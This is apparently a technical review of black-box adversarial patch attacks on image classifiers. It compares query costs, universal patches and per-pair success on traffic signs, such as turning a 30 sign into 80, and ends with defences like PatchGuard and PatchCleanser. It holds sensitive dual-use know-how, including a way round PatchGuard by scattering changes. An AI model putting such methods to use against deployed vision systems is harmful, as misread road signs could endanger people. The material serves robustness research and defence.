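A good starting point may also help mainly on images that were easy anyway. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used the public model CLIP to prepare a whole-image change as the starting point for a hard-label attack. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the attacks needed 12 or fewer. The other half must therefore have averaged about 4,700.

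The same issue limits how much an attacker saves by trying a transferred patch first. If it works on a share q of images, and a search from scratch takes C queries on average, the expected cost is

`1 + (1 - q) * C`

An attacker can first use one query to test a transferred patch, then run a search only if the patch fails. If the patch works on 30% of images and the search averages 796 queries, as STROKE does on ResNet-50, the attacker needs about 558 queries per image on average. This estimate assumes that the patch works equally often on easy and hard images. If it works only on the easiest 30%, and a search would have taken 50 queries on each of those, the attacker saves an average of just 14 queries per image.

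### One patch for many images

An attacker can find a universal patch with a single search in advance. Croce and colleagues adapted Patch-RS to find targeted universal patches without a substitute model. The search places a 50 x 50 patch at random positions on 30 training images and keeps only changes to the patch that lower the total target-class loss over all 30 images. After every 10,000 changes, it draws new images and positions so that the patch doesn't become too specialised.

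They then tested the finished patches on 500 images, at 100 random positions on each. VGG assigned the target label to 70.8% of the altered images, and ResNet-50 to 30.4%.

The paper's main text gives the budget as 100,000 queries, but according to the appendix these are 100,000 changes, each tested on 30 images. Counting every image submitted, one patch takes 3 million queries, which would cost about $4,500 at Google's current price.

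Spread over 1,000 victim images, the search costs 3,000 queries per image, plus one to submit the image itself:

| Network | Success rate | Queries per image | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 70.8% | 3,001 | about 4,240 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.4% | 3,001 | about 9,870 |

A separate Patch-RS search for each image averaged 22,912 queries on VGG, with a success rate similar to the universal patch's and a smaller patch (40 x 40). The universal patch uses fewer queries in total after about 131 images. Over a million images, it averages four queries per image, including the queries used to make it.

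These savings apply only if the attacker wants the same target class every time. Covering all 43 classes of traffic sign would take 43 patches at 3 million queries each, or 129 million queries. If the attacker used them on one image for each of the 1,806 victim-target pairs, the average would be about 71,000 queries per image.

The attacker also can't be sure that the search will produce a good patch. On ResNet-50, patches for "digital clock" worked 92.5% of the time, but those for "colobus", a kind of monkey, never did. For "Rottweiler", the average was 44.4%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across three runs of the same search. When a patch fails on one image, the attacker can try it in another position with one more query, although it probably fails in every position on some images.

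Using ready-made patches avoids even the first search. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides patches optimised on a group of models so that they transfer to others, and 50,000 images that already contain them. It presents them as a quick but approximate test of a model's robustness, because an attack made for that model measures it more accurately.

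## What do success rates across victim-target pairs show?

Very different patterns of failure can produce the same average success rate. GRAPHITE's minimum-query version failed on 141 of the 1,806 victim-target pairs of traffic signs, a success rate of 92.2%. If three of the 43 signs could not be changed to any of their 42 targets, they would account for 126 of those failures, and attacks on the other 40 signs would almost always succeed. If the failures were spread evenly instead, an attacker could get any sign misclassified, but each sign would have about three targets for which the attack failed.

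Testing every pair can distinguish these patterns. It also shows which classes are easy to confuse, and whether turning one class into another is as hard as the reverse.

### Ten traffic signs in both directions

Feng and colleagues published results for all 90 victim-target pairs among ten signs, using the full version of GRAPHITE with 100 transformations. Each cell below gives the attack's transform-robustness and its mask size in pixels, out of 1,024. Rows are victims and columns are targets. The figures in brackets show how often the network recognised the unaltered sign under the same transformations.

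| Victim | Stop | 30 | 80 | Pedestrians | Turn left | Yield | Caution | Roundabout | End of overtaking limit | Do not enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | (92%) | 86%, 88 | 85%, 123 | 79%, 105 | 80%, 51 | 82%, 96 | 80%, 131 | 90%, 92 | 77%, 138 | 71%, 97 |
| 30 | 77%, 161 | (100%) | 88%, 18 | 94%, 140 | 94%, 74 | 89%, 152 | 88%, 175 | 99%, 45 | 61%, 210 | 93%, 156 |
| 80 | 79%, 171 | 97%, 13 | (88%) | 87%, 228 | 88%, 132 | 91%, 173 | 95%, 162 | 97%, 41 | 62%, 213 | 65%, 122 |
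| Pedestrians | 50%, 398 | 73%, 398 | 52%, 398 | (95%) | 86%, 198 | 79%, 254 | 100%, 28 | 0%, 398 | 79%, 205 | 88%, 190 |
| Turn left | 73%, 111 | 85%, 72 | 71%, 120 | 85%, 92 | (100%) | 81%, 122 | 71%, 93 | 80%, 74 | 71%, 263 | 71%, 148 |
| Yield | 0%, 436 | 58%, 436 | 7%, 436 | 4%, 436 | 92%, 81 | (100%) | 46%, 436 | 87%, 157 | 83%, 198 | 57%, 436 |
| Caution | 56%, 398 | 84%, 398 | 70%, 398 | 90%, 23 | 80%, 133 | 69%, 225 | (100%) | 0%, 398 | 78%, 133 | 77%, 161 |
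| Roundabout | 74%, 172 | 91%, 43 | 73%, 75 | 86%, 92 | 77%, 62 | 78%, 106 | 76%, 133 | (99%) | 72%, 218 | 69%, 114 |
| End of overtaking limit | 72%, 142 | 83%, 123 | 82%, 141 | 74%, 159 | 91%, 137 | 92%, 137 | 78%, 175 | 90%, 90 | (73%) | 79%, 182 |
| Do not enter | 79%, 42 | 89%, 85 | 89%, 79 | 81%, 106 | 82%, 106 | 67%, 153 | 82%, 117 | 91%, 62 | 73%, 242 | (99%) |

The four smallest masks belong to two pairs of similar signs. Turning a speed limit of 30 into one of 80 took 18 pixels, and the reverse took 13. The two signs differ only in their first digit, and closing the open side of a 3 makes an 8, so a person might misread some of these altered signs too. The pedestrian and caution signs are both red-bordered triangles that differ in the symbol inside, and changing one into the other took 28 pixels in one direction and 23 in the other.

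Other easy pairs look very different. An 80 speed-limit sign is white with a red ring and a roundabout sign is blue with white arrows, yet changing 41 pixels made the classifier label the first as the second with 97% robustness.

Three attacks failed completely: yield to stop, pedestrians to roundabout and caution to roundabout. All three pairs worked in the opposite direction. For example, turning a stop sign into a yield sign took 96 pixels and reached 82% robustness, while the reverse failed even with 436 pixels.

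Such an asymmetry is possible because the label need not change halfway between two images. Suppose an attacker gradually blends image A into image B, and the label changes from A to B 70% of the way through. Changing the label from A to B then takes 70% of the full blend, but changing it from B to A takes only 30%.

Among the seven round or octagonal signs, though, difficulty was fairly similar in both directions. Only three of their 21 combinations needed a mask more than twice as large in one direction as in the other. The large asymmetries all involve a triangular sign. In 19 of the 21 combinations of a triangular sign and a sign of another shape, the attack needed a larger mask when the triangle was the victim.

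### Is the shape of the sign the reason?

Feng and colleagues give two reasons why triangular victims are harder. The attack has to overcome the difference in shape, and there isn't enough room on a triangle for the whole target sign. Grouping the 90 pairs by shape helps to separate these explanations:

| Victim | Target | Pairs | Average transform-robustness | Average mask | Masks that never shrank |
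|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| round or octagonal | round or octagonal | 42 | 80.9% | 115 pixels | 0 |
| round or octagonal | triangular | 21 | 82.7% | 136 pixels | 0 |
| triangular | round or octagonal | 21 | 59.9% | 304 pixels | 12 |
| triangular | triangular | 6 | 64.7% | 234 pixels | 2 |

Lack of room explains the results in the table better than a difference in shape does, since a triangle fits inside a circle more easily than a circle fits inside a triangle. If shape were the main obstacle, turning a round sign into a triangular one should also have been hard, but it was about as easy as turning one round sign into another.

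Room can't fully explain the results either. The roundabout sign worked on the yield sign with 157 pixels but failed on the caution sign, even though the two triangles have nearly the same area. The "turn left ahead" sign, which is also round, worked on all three triangles with 81 to 198 pixels. This may be because a triangle cuts off different parts of each target, and some parts affect the network's classification more than others. Feng and colleagues suggest shrinking the target sign to fit the victim, which would directly test the room explanation.

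The masks of 398 and 436 pixels cover the whole victim sign, probably because the overlay started well below the 65% robustness that GRAPHITE's removal step has to preserve. Boosting could then raise the robustness but not shrink the mask. The attack from caution to 30, for example, ended with 84% robustness and a mask of 398 pixels, although a much smaller mask might have worked.

An attacker with access to the model's gradients could solve many of these hard pairs. Of the 14 attacks whose masks never shrank, 13 ended with robustness below 80%. The white-box version of GRAPHITE, whose masks also had to stay inside the victim sign, exceeded 80% on 84 of the same 90 pairs, so it succeeded on at least seven of those 13. Its six failures had masks averaging about 43% of the image, roughly the area of a triangular sign, so triangles were probably still the hardest victims.

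The rule that all changes must stay inside the sign also accounts for much of the variation between pairs. When Feng and colleagues dropped it for all 1,806 pairs, the standard deviation of robustness fell from 17.5 to 8.8 percentage points. Digital attacks don't need this rule, so the pairs probably differ less under them than in the table.

A target can also look hard because of the attack's settings. On round and octagonal victims, attacks targeting the "end of overtaking limit" sign needed an average of 214 pixels, compared with 67 to 137 for the other targets of those shapes. But the network recognised the unaltered sign under only 73% of the transformations. An overlay of that sign probably starts near 73%, so its robustness can fall only about eight percentage points before it reaches the 65% limit and the mask stops shrinking.

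### One random target for each image

ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 999,000 victim-target pairs, so researchers usually sample them. Gupta and colleagues gave each of 500 images one random target, which covers at most 0.05% of the pairs. Only about one in eight samples of this size would include at least one pair of classes tested in both directions.

The result is an estimate of how hard a random target is on average. Most random targets are not closely related to the victim. About 120 of the ImageNet classes are dog breeds, but a random target for a photograph of a dog is another breed only about 12% of the time. If similar classes are easier to confuse, as some of the traffic signs were, an attacker who would accept any related class should succeed more often than this average.

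These are the targeted results with a nominal 2% of the image area and 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries, with failures counted as 10,000:

| Network | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.0%, 7,544 | 57.8%, 7,148 | 20.0%, 8,885 |
| VGG-16 | 80.0%, 4,417 | 35.4%, 8,295 | 30.8%, 8,425 |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.8%, 5,684 | 48.2%, 7,552 | 17.8%, 9,057 |

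As with the untargeted results, the figures for IMPACT and Patch-RS come from the IMPACT paper by Yang and colleagues. For targeted attacks, Gupta and colleagues also shortened STROKE's bars from 24 pixels to 6.

Which network is hardest to fool depends on the attack. ResNet-50 was the hardest for STROKE and VGG-16 the easiest, but the reverse was true for IMPACT. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that the network itself resists targeted patches.

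Many attacks also failed because they ran out of queries. Raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries increased STROKE's success rate on ResNet-50 from 27.2% to 43.0% and IMPACT's from 38.4% to 57.8%, and neither rate seems close to its maximum.

With 500 images, a success rate of 43% has a standard error of

`sqrt(0.43 * 0.57 / 500) = 0.022`

or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either way. The gap of nearly 15 points between STROKE and IMPACT on ResNet-50 is too large to be chance. The gap of 4.6 points between IMPACT and Patch-RS on VGG-16 could be, at least if the two attacks used separate samples. Gupta and colleagues averaged their own results over three random seeds, which reduces the luck in the search but not the uncertainty from testing only 500 images.

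### Do more classes make a target harder to reach?

Gupta and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred. They used ResNet-50, a nominal 5% of the area and up to 5,000 queries:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 100%, 186 | 80.8%, 1,551 |
| IMPACT | 92.7%, 1,634 | 90.1%, 1,556 |
| Patch-RS | 85.3%, 2,155 | 82.5%, 2,311 |

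With ten times as many classes, STROKE needed about eight times as many queries and failed on 19% of images. But the success rates of IMPACT and Patch-RS fell by less than three percentage points, and IMPACT needed slightly fewer queries. The extra classes alone can't explain STROKE's drop in success unless its search method is unusually sensitive to them.

The number of classes should have some effect, because the target class must have a higher score than every other class, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 10 would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Real scores aren't independent, but this suggests that going from 100 to 1,000 classes should matter somewhat less than going from 10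 to 100.

The actual drop from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet was much larger. With 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, STROKE's success rate fell from 80.8% to 27.2%, IMPACT's from 90.1% to 38.4%, and Patch-RS's from 82.5% to 12.2%. Differences other than the number of classes probably explain much of this drop. The ImageNet attacks could change only 2% of the image area instead of 5%, although that is still about 20 times as many pixels. The networks were also trained on different images at different resolutions.

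Zhou and colleagues' hard-label attack, RLGPA, reached its target class more often on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It could change up to 1% of an image's colour values, scattered anywhere in the image. It succeeded on 61% of 100 CIFAR-10 images with 2,000 queries, and on 88.5% of 200 ImageNet images with 20,000 queries. ImageNet had 100 times as many classes, but the attacker had ten times as many queries there and could change about 1,500 values per image instead of 30.

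A cleaner test would attack one ImageNet network twice with the same images, patch area and query budget, first with all 1,000 classes and then with the scores of all but ten classes removed. Any difference would then come from the number of classes.

### Hard pairs or weak attacks?

One of the earliest tests of every victim-target pair used handwritten digits. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose two pixels at a time and sets both to full intensity. With one example of each digit and no limit on the number of pixels changed, the attack succeeded on all 90 pairs.

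The main experiment then used 30,000 images and attacked each with all nine wrong digits as targets. That gave about 3,000 attacks per pair, so one unusual image has little effect on a pair's results. The attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.1% of cases and changed 4% of the pixels on average. The paper also defines a hardness measure to identify classes that are easier to exploit than others.

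Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, looked for hard cases among hard-label attacks that change the whole image. A case was a victim image paired with a starting image from the target class, and it counted as hard if the change was still above a fixed size, usually 0.9, after 50,000 queries. (Earlier papers had reported typical changes below 0.3 after 10,000.)

On CIFAR-10, hard cases were much more common for some pairs of classes than for others. For one photograph of a car with "dog" as the target, even 100,000 queries brought no improvement. The median change does not show such cases, so Vo and colleagues also report the mean.

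Difficulty depended on the photographs as well as the classes. Vo and colleagues took 100 hard cases for each set of attacks and tried ten starting images for every victim, and the size of the final change varied widely. In one example with two pictures of dogs, the Boundary Attack did better starting from one, while HopSkipJump did better starting from the other. With only one picture per class, it is therefore impossible to tell whether the class is hard or the picture was an unlucky choice.

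Much of the difficulty also came from the attacks. RamBoAttack starts with an existing method and, when progress stalls, changes small square blocks of the image instead of every pixel at once. It left about a tenth as many hard pairs as earlier methods did for size limits between 0.9 and 1.1, and about half as many for a stricter limit of 0.7.

Vo and colleagues collected 115 cases that were hard for RamBoAttack and tested whether other methods would do better on them. The older attacks did worse. The difficulty of these cases may therefore reflect real resistance in the network rather than a weakness of one attack, although a better attack might still solve them.

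Success rates may differ across pairs partly because some photographs lie further than others from the decision boundary, where the label changes. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of many black-box attacks, sorted ImageNet photographs by the number of queries needed to attack them and plotted the boundaries around them. The photographs that needed more queries lay much further from a boundary. A targeted attack has to cross the boundary of the chosen class, so the same photograph can be easy to attack for one target and hard for another.

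### What an attacker can choose

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can avoid the hard pairs. In Feng and colleagues' table, each of the ten victims had at least one target that needed no more than 90 pixels, 8.8% of the image, and reached at least 79% robustness. Even for the yield sign, which had the worst average, changing 81 pixels produced "turn left ahead" with 92% robustness.

The table therefore suggests that small changes could make this network misread all ten of these pictures, and that the attacker could often choose among many wrong answers. It doesn't establish that yield signs are safe from being read as stop signs, because a failed search doesn't prove that no patch exists. A success shows that at least one patch works on one picture, but not how common such patches are or whether the same pair would be easy on another network.

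A success rate across all pairs also gives every error equal weight, so it doesn't measure danger. Misreading a 30 speed limit sign as 80 could cause a serious accident, and would usually matter much more than misreading a caution sign as a pedestrian sign. A risk estimate would have to weight each pair by how much harm the error could do and how likely someone is to attempt the attack.

The 1,806 attacks also provide less evidence than the same number of independent attacks would, because they share 43 pictures. If they were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 92.2% success rate would be about 1 percentage point. But each picture is the victim in 42 attacks and supplies the target material in another 42, so one unusual picture can affect 84 results. If all the attacks on the same victim tended to succeed or fail together, the sample would effectively contain 43 cases, and the margin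 would be about 8 points.

Measuring each pair's success rate to within 10 percentage points would take up to 96 independent images per pair. All 1,806 pairs would require about 173,000 attacks, or 98 million queries at 566 per attack. Testing several pictures for a few dozen pairs, in both directions, would take far fewer queries and would show whether asymmetries like the one between stop and yield come from the classes or from the particular pictures used.

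## When can two query counts be compared?

GRAPHITE's low-query version averaged 566 queries, STROKE averaged 796 on ResNet-50, and Patch-RS averaged 2,808 on the same network. These averages can't be used to rank the three attacks, because GRAPHITE's leaves out failures, while the other two count each failure as 10,000 queries. The attacks also changed very different amounts of the image.

### Counting the failures

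Suppose an attack runs on 100 images with a budget of 10,000 queries. It succeeds on 90 of them after 300 queries each and fails on the other 10. The mean over successes is 300. If each failure counts as the full budget, the mean over all images is

`(90 * 300 + 10 * 10,000) / 100 = 1,270`

Both figures are correct. An attacker who can't tell in advance which images will fail also uses queries on those images, so each success takes 127,000 / 90, or about 1,411, queries on average. *BlackboxBench* uses a ratio of this kind, average queries divided by success rate, to compare how hard different networks are to attack.

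A mean over successes favours attacks that fail on hard images. An attack that succeeded only on the 50 easiest images, at 100 queries each, would have a mean of 100 and look three times as fast. Croce and colleagues include all images in the mean for this reason. But the mean over all images depends on the budget. If the same 10 images still failed with a budget of 50,000, the mean would rise from 1,270 to 5,270, even though the query counts for the other 90 stayed the same.

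An attack that stops early on images it fails to fool can have a lower mean query count than an attack that succeeds more often. In Croce and colleagues' targeted tests on VGG, TPA succeeded on 5.1% of images with a mean of 29,934 queries, while the version of LOAP that estimates gradients succeeded on 23.9% with a mean of 44,134. TPA has the lower mean because it can stop before using all 50,000 queries.

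For an attack that always uses its full budget Q before failing, and has a success rate s, the two means are related by

`mean over all = s * (mean over successes) + (1 - s) * Q`

If each failed image is counted at the full query budget, raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 adds exactly 5,000 queries to the total for every image that still fails. Published means can be checked against this minimum increase. In Gupta and colleagues' table, IMPACT failed on 10% of images with the larger budget, on ResNet-50 with 1% of the image area. Its mean should therefore have risen by at least 500, but it rose by only 282, from 1,236 to 1,518. These figures come from the IMPACT paper by Yang and colleagues, who may have used different settings for each budget or counted failures differently. STROKE failed on 7.2% of images, so its mean should have risen by at least 360, and it rose by 424.

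### Medians and curves

The median is less sensitive to failures. In the example, it is 300 whatever the budget, because more than half of the attacks succeed. When more than half fail, the median over all images equals the budget. On ResNet-50, LOAP with estimated gradients succeeded on 40.6% of images, so its median was the budget of 10,000 queries.

A median query count also depends on whether it covers all images or only successful attacks. If 80% of attacks succeed, the median over all images is the query count by which 62.5% of the successful attacks have finished, since 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

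A curve of success against queries contains all of these figures. For each number of queries q, it shows the share F(q) of images on which the attack has succeeded by then. The curve ends at the success rate and reaches 50% at the median. The area above it is the mean over all images:

`mean over all = (1 - F(0)) + (1 - F(1)) + ... + (1 - F(Q - 1))`

In the example, the first 300 terms are 1 and the other 9,700 are 0.1, which again gives 300 + 970 = 1,270.

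Two curves can cross, so the better attack may depend on the budget. Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of images after 50 queries and never on the rest, while another succeeds on every image after 400. The first is better with a budget of 100 and the second with a budget of 10,000. A curve from a run with a large budget also only roughly predicts the results of a run with a small one, because attacks such as Patch-RS set the size of their changes according to the budget.

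Hard-label attacks that start from a target-class image need a different curve because they have the target label from the start. BlackboxBench plots the size of the remaining change against the number of queries. For a patch attack, the equivalent of this size is the remaining patch area.

### What counts as one query?

Some papers count steps rather than queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on defenses against score-based attacks, notes that producing one new candidate can take several queries, so an attack may take fewer steps than queries. GRAPHITE's full version, for example, uses 100 queries for one measurement.

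Gupta and colleagues count rounds in which each image still under attack gets at most one new candidate. They leave out the first query, on the unaltered image. Omitting one query barely changes an average of 796, but it would matter for the attacks with 20 substitute models, which needed only two or three queries.

Some queries can also count for more than others, as when a filter flags them. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) adapts hard-label attacks to minimise the weighted total. Suppose a flagged query counts as ten ordinary ones. An attack with 500 queries, 200 flagged, totals 300 + 2,000 = 2,300, while one with 800 queries, 50 flagged, totals 750 + 500 = 1,250. The paper reports improvements of up to 40% over earlier methods in some settings.

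### Measuring the area

Feng and colleagues measured GRAPHITE's average mask on a 32 x 32 grid, where it covers 108 pixels, or 10.5% of the image. On the full 244 x 244 picture, that is about 6,270 pixels. The mask covers about 16 times as many pixels as a 20 x 20 patch on an ImageNet photograph, and about 13 times as large a share of the image.

The share is the fairer measure here because the traffic-sign network shrinks every picture to 32 x 32 before classifying it, so the enlarged mask gives the attacker no extra detail. GRAPHITE has fewer colour values to set, 324 (108 x 3) compared with 1,200 for the 20 x 20 patch.

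Patch-RS's 0.8% of the area is also a limit on every image, while GRAPHITE's 10.5% is the average size of its masks. Even the smallest mask in Feng and colleagues' table of 90 pairs, from the full version of GRAPHITE, covers 13 grid pixels, or 1.3%.

STROKE's 2% is a threshold on the average area across the whole batch, not a limit on each image or a measured average. When the average reaches 2%, the attack stops adding strokes and starts replacing them. The average includes images on which the attack has already succeeded. Suppose the attack succeeds on 80 of 100 images with 0.5% of the area each. Strokes can then cover 8% of each of the other 20 images before the average reaches 2%, because 0.8 * 0.5 + 0.2 * 8 = 2.

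On VGG-16, where the average attack needs only about seven strokes, the threshold probably never took effect. If all 500 images ran as one batch, the attack could have kept adding strokes to the hard images, limited only by a separate cap on the number of strokes. After 1,000 queries, an image could have had 40 strokes covering up to 3.8% of its area.

STROKE can exceed the 2% area limit on hard images, while Patch-RS has to stay within it on every image. This difference matters most when success rates are close to 100%, because only the hard images then separate the attacks. A stricter test would apply the same limit to STROKE or report the final area for every success.

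### The same attack, run twice

The table compares the Patch-RS figures from the IMPACT paper with Gupta and colleagues' reruns, which used the public Patch-RS code. Both sets are for untargeted attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries. The last two columns use the formula above to remove the failures, assuming both papers count each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

| Network | Area | Published | Rerun | Queries per successful attack, published | Queries per successful attack, rerun |
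|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 88.2%, 1,990 | 83.3%, 2,406 | 918 | 883 |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 93.6%, 1,408 | 92.4%, 1,557 | 821 | 866 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 86.2%, 2,175 | 82.1%, 3,589 | 922 | 2,190 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2% | 91.8%, 1,524 | 94.3%, 2,915 | 767 | 2,485 |

On ResNet-50, successful attacks took almost the same number of queries in the original run and the rerun. On ViT-B/16, they took 2.4 times as many queries in the rerun at 1% of the image area and 3.2 times as many at 2%. Failures can't explain the higher mean at 2%, because attacks succeeded more often in the rerun.

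The ResNet-50 figures from the reruns are broadly consistent with earlier results, but the ViT-B/16 query counts are not. Gupta and colleagues describe the reruns as broadly consistent and don't explain the ViT-B/16 gap. Possible causes include differences in test images, software and trained weights, since several sets of weights share the name ViT-B/16.

STROKE's advantage over Patch-RS depends on which Patch-RS figure is used. STROKE's average of 1,131 queries on ViT-B/16 is 26% below the published figure but 61% below the one from the rerun. A rerun can also lower a rival attack's query count. On ResNet-50, IMPACT's average fell from 1,044 queries in its own paper to 839 in Gupta and colleagues' test.

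### What a fair comparison fixes

A fair comparison keeps eight things the same: the feedback from the model, the goal, the model itself, the images, the rule for area, the query budget, the material the attack starts with, and any preparation on other models. It also counts failures in the same way. The three averages at the start of this section differ on most of these points:

| | GRAPHITE, low-query version | STROKE | Patch-RS |
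|---|---|---|---|
| Average queries | 566 | 796 | 2,808 |
| Feedback | top label | scores | scores |
| Goal | chosen class | any wrong class | any wrong class |
| Model | traffic signs, 43 classes | ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50, 1,000 classes |
| Images | 43 pictures in 1,806 pairs | 500 photographs | 500 photographs |
| Area | 10.5% on average, no limit | 2% threshold on the batch average | 0.8% on every image |
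| Query budget | 20,000, for boosting only | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting material | picture of the target sign | none | none |
| Preparation on other models | none | none | none |
| Failures | left out | count as 10,000 | count as 10,000 |

GRAPHITE had less feedback and a harder goal than STROKE, but it also had a much larger area and a picture of the target class. Nobody can work out from these figures how many queries GRAPHITE would need under STROKE's conditions.

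Comparing attacks under unequal conditions has led to wrong conclusions about which is better. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by what each attacker knows and can do. They found that some papers compare a new attack with older ones that had less information or access. In one case, the new attack had access to substitute models, and its claimed advantage disappeared when they gave the older attack the same kind of access.

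Using more feedback doesn't always make an attack better, either. Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a model that returns only the top label and its score. Their adapted version of Square Attack clearly beat the previous best method for this setting. But SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the score, did better still for most of the range up to 100,000 queries. New score-based attacks should therefore also be compared with the best hard-label attacks.

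Different query budgets also distort averages. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports a 100% success rate within 3,500 queries and compares its attack with others that were allowed up to 10,000. The smaller budget makes the success rate more impressive, but it also keeps the attack's average from exceeding 3,500, while the other attacks' averages may include images that took up to 10,000 queries.

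A larger budget can also show whether attacks fail for lack of queries. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests attacks on defended models, quadrupled the budgets of its two best attacks to check whether this explained their lower success rates.

### Rankings from a shared benchmark

BlackboxBench comes closest to a fair large-scale test. It runs 29 query attacks in one codebase, on the same images and networks, and reports the success rate and the mean and median number of queries for each. MCG ranked first among score-based attacks, with PRGF close behind, and CISA ranked first among hard-label attacks.

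All three use substitute models, so the benchmark doesn't hold preparation constant. Among attacks without substitutes, Square Attack leads the score-based random searches, and SignHunter leads the score-based methods that estimate gradients.

The choice of images had little effect on how the attacks ranked. When BlackboxBench repeated its tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the order stayed the same, although results for individual photographs varied widely.

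The limit on how much an attack may change an image had a large effect on success rates. When score-based attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the full range, none succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, all but one reached 100%, so success rates could no longer distinguish those attacks. A large area limit could hide differences between patch attacks in the same way.

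Giving every attack the same number of steps can also be unfair. Several transfer attacks in BlackboxBench did best with 10 steps on the substitute model and got worse with more. Suya and colleagues suggest comparing transfer attacks by running time instead, since an attack with faster steps can then take more of them.

BlackboxBench tests only faint changes to the whole image, so its rankings don't apply to patches. The patch benchmark by Kimhi and colleagues compares patch positions rather than query counts. The closest equivalent for patch query counts is Gupta and colleagues' matched test of STROKE, IMPACT and Patch-RS, which covers one network and one nominal patch area. A fuller benchmark would run each attack on several networks, with the same area limit on every image, and publish a curve of success against queries for each limit.

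## How do defences change the patch size and the number of queries needed?

Almost all of these query counts come from networks with no defence. Some defences can increase the number of queries an attacker needs, for example from 500 to 5,000. Others, called certified defences, come with a proof that no patch within a stated size and shape can change the network's answer on a given image, however many queries the attacker makes.

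### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, an attack alters the training images, and the network learns to give the correct label anyway. Gupta and colleagues tested STROKE on two ResNet-50 networks trained in this way, using untargeted attacks with a nominal 2% of the image area:

| ResNet-50 | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 98.4% | 796 |
| trained against changes with a total size of up to 3.0 | 100% | 381 |
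| trained against changes of up to 4/255 per value | 100% | 243 |

The adversarially trained networks were easier to attack than the ordinary one. Failed attacks explain only part of the difference in query counts, since STROKE's successful attacks on the ordinary network averaged about 646 queries.

The training didn't help because it taught the networks to ignore faint changes to the whole image and included nothing like a few bold marks. For example, if one 24 x 2 stroke changes each of its 144 colour values by 0.5, each change is about 32 times one network's limit of 4/255. The total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares, is 6, twice the other network's limit of 3.0.

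Gupta and colleagues don't explain why the attacks needed fewer queries on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the correct class may have started with a smaller lead over the others.

Training a network against the kind of attack it will face can help. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and Liu trained against attacks on a few pixels kept 61.8% accuracy under Sparse-RS. Feng and colleagues suggest training on GRAPHITE's attacks, but they didn't try it. At 566 model runs per image, attacking each of 26,640 training images once would take about 15 million runs.

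### Limiting what one area can contribute

PatchGuard, a certified defence from 2021, uses a network with small receptive fields, so a small patch can affect only a few cells. To outweigh the rest of the image and change the label, those cells have to produce abnormally large values. PatchGuard looks for such values and removes them.

In the toy model with 49 cells, the 45 unpatched cells give the correct class a lead of 90 points. To overturn that lead, the 4 patched cells need an average below -22.5, which stands out. If the defence removes those cells, the lead of 90 points remains. If the attacker keeps the values modest to avoid removal, the patched cells can't overcome the lead.

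This protection greatly reduces accuracy, because each cell uses too little of the picture to identify large objects. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, PatchGuard classified 54.6% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 82.3% for an undefended ResNet. For 26.0% of the photographs, it could guarantee the correct label against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

PatchGuard mainly tests its defence against a patch in one place. An attack split into several pieces can reach many cells and doesn't need an extreme value in any of them. If it reaches 30 of the 49 cells in the toy model, the other 19 contribute 38 points, and the 30 only have to average below about -1.3 to outweigh them.

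Feng and colleagues used this gap to attack a CIFAR-10 network defended by PatchGuard, with access only to its labels. Over 50 random pairs of images, GRAPHITE reached an average transform-robustness of 72.5% with 153,400 queries. The masks averaged 168.5 pixels, or 16.5% of the image. In one example, changing 10 pixels switched the network's label from dog to cat, but only 17 of the 50 masks had fewer than 102 pixels.

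Without PatchGuard, GRAPHITE reached 87.4% on CIFAR-10 with 141,900 queries and masks covering 12.3% of the image. Attacks on the defended network needed about a third more area and 8% more queries, and were less robust. This comparison is rough because the networks differed and the transformations may have too.

PatchGuard did better against STROKE, Gupta and colleagues' attack, which succeeded on 55.2% of ImageNet photographs and averaged 4,817 queries. Failed attacks contributed 4,480 queries to that average. Successful attacks averaged about 610 queries, slightly fewer than on the undefended ResNet-50. PatchGuard seems to have protected some images well and others hardly at all, rather than increasing the number of queries every attack needed.

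PatchGuard's proof doesn't cover changes scattered over the image, so neither result contradicts it. But a digital attacker has no reason to use only one patch.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds

PatchCleanser, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, works with any classifier because it changes only the input. It hides parts of the image behind blank squares, which the paper calls masks, and checks whether the label stays the same.

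The covers must be large enough and close enough together that at least one of them completely hides any patch of the stated size. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring covers start s pixels apart, each cover must be at least

`m = p + s - 1`

pixels wide. Take an "image" that is a single row of 8 pixels, with a patch 2 pixels wide. With s = 2, the covers are 3 pixels wide, and four are enough: A hides pixels 1 to 3, B hides 3 to 5, C hides 5 to 7 and D hides 6 to 8.

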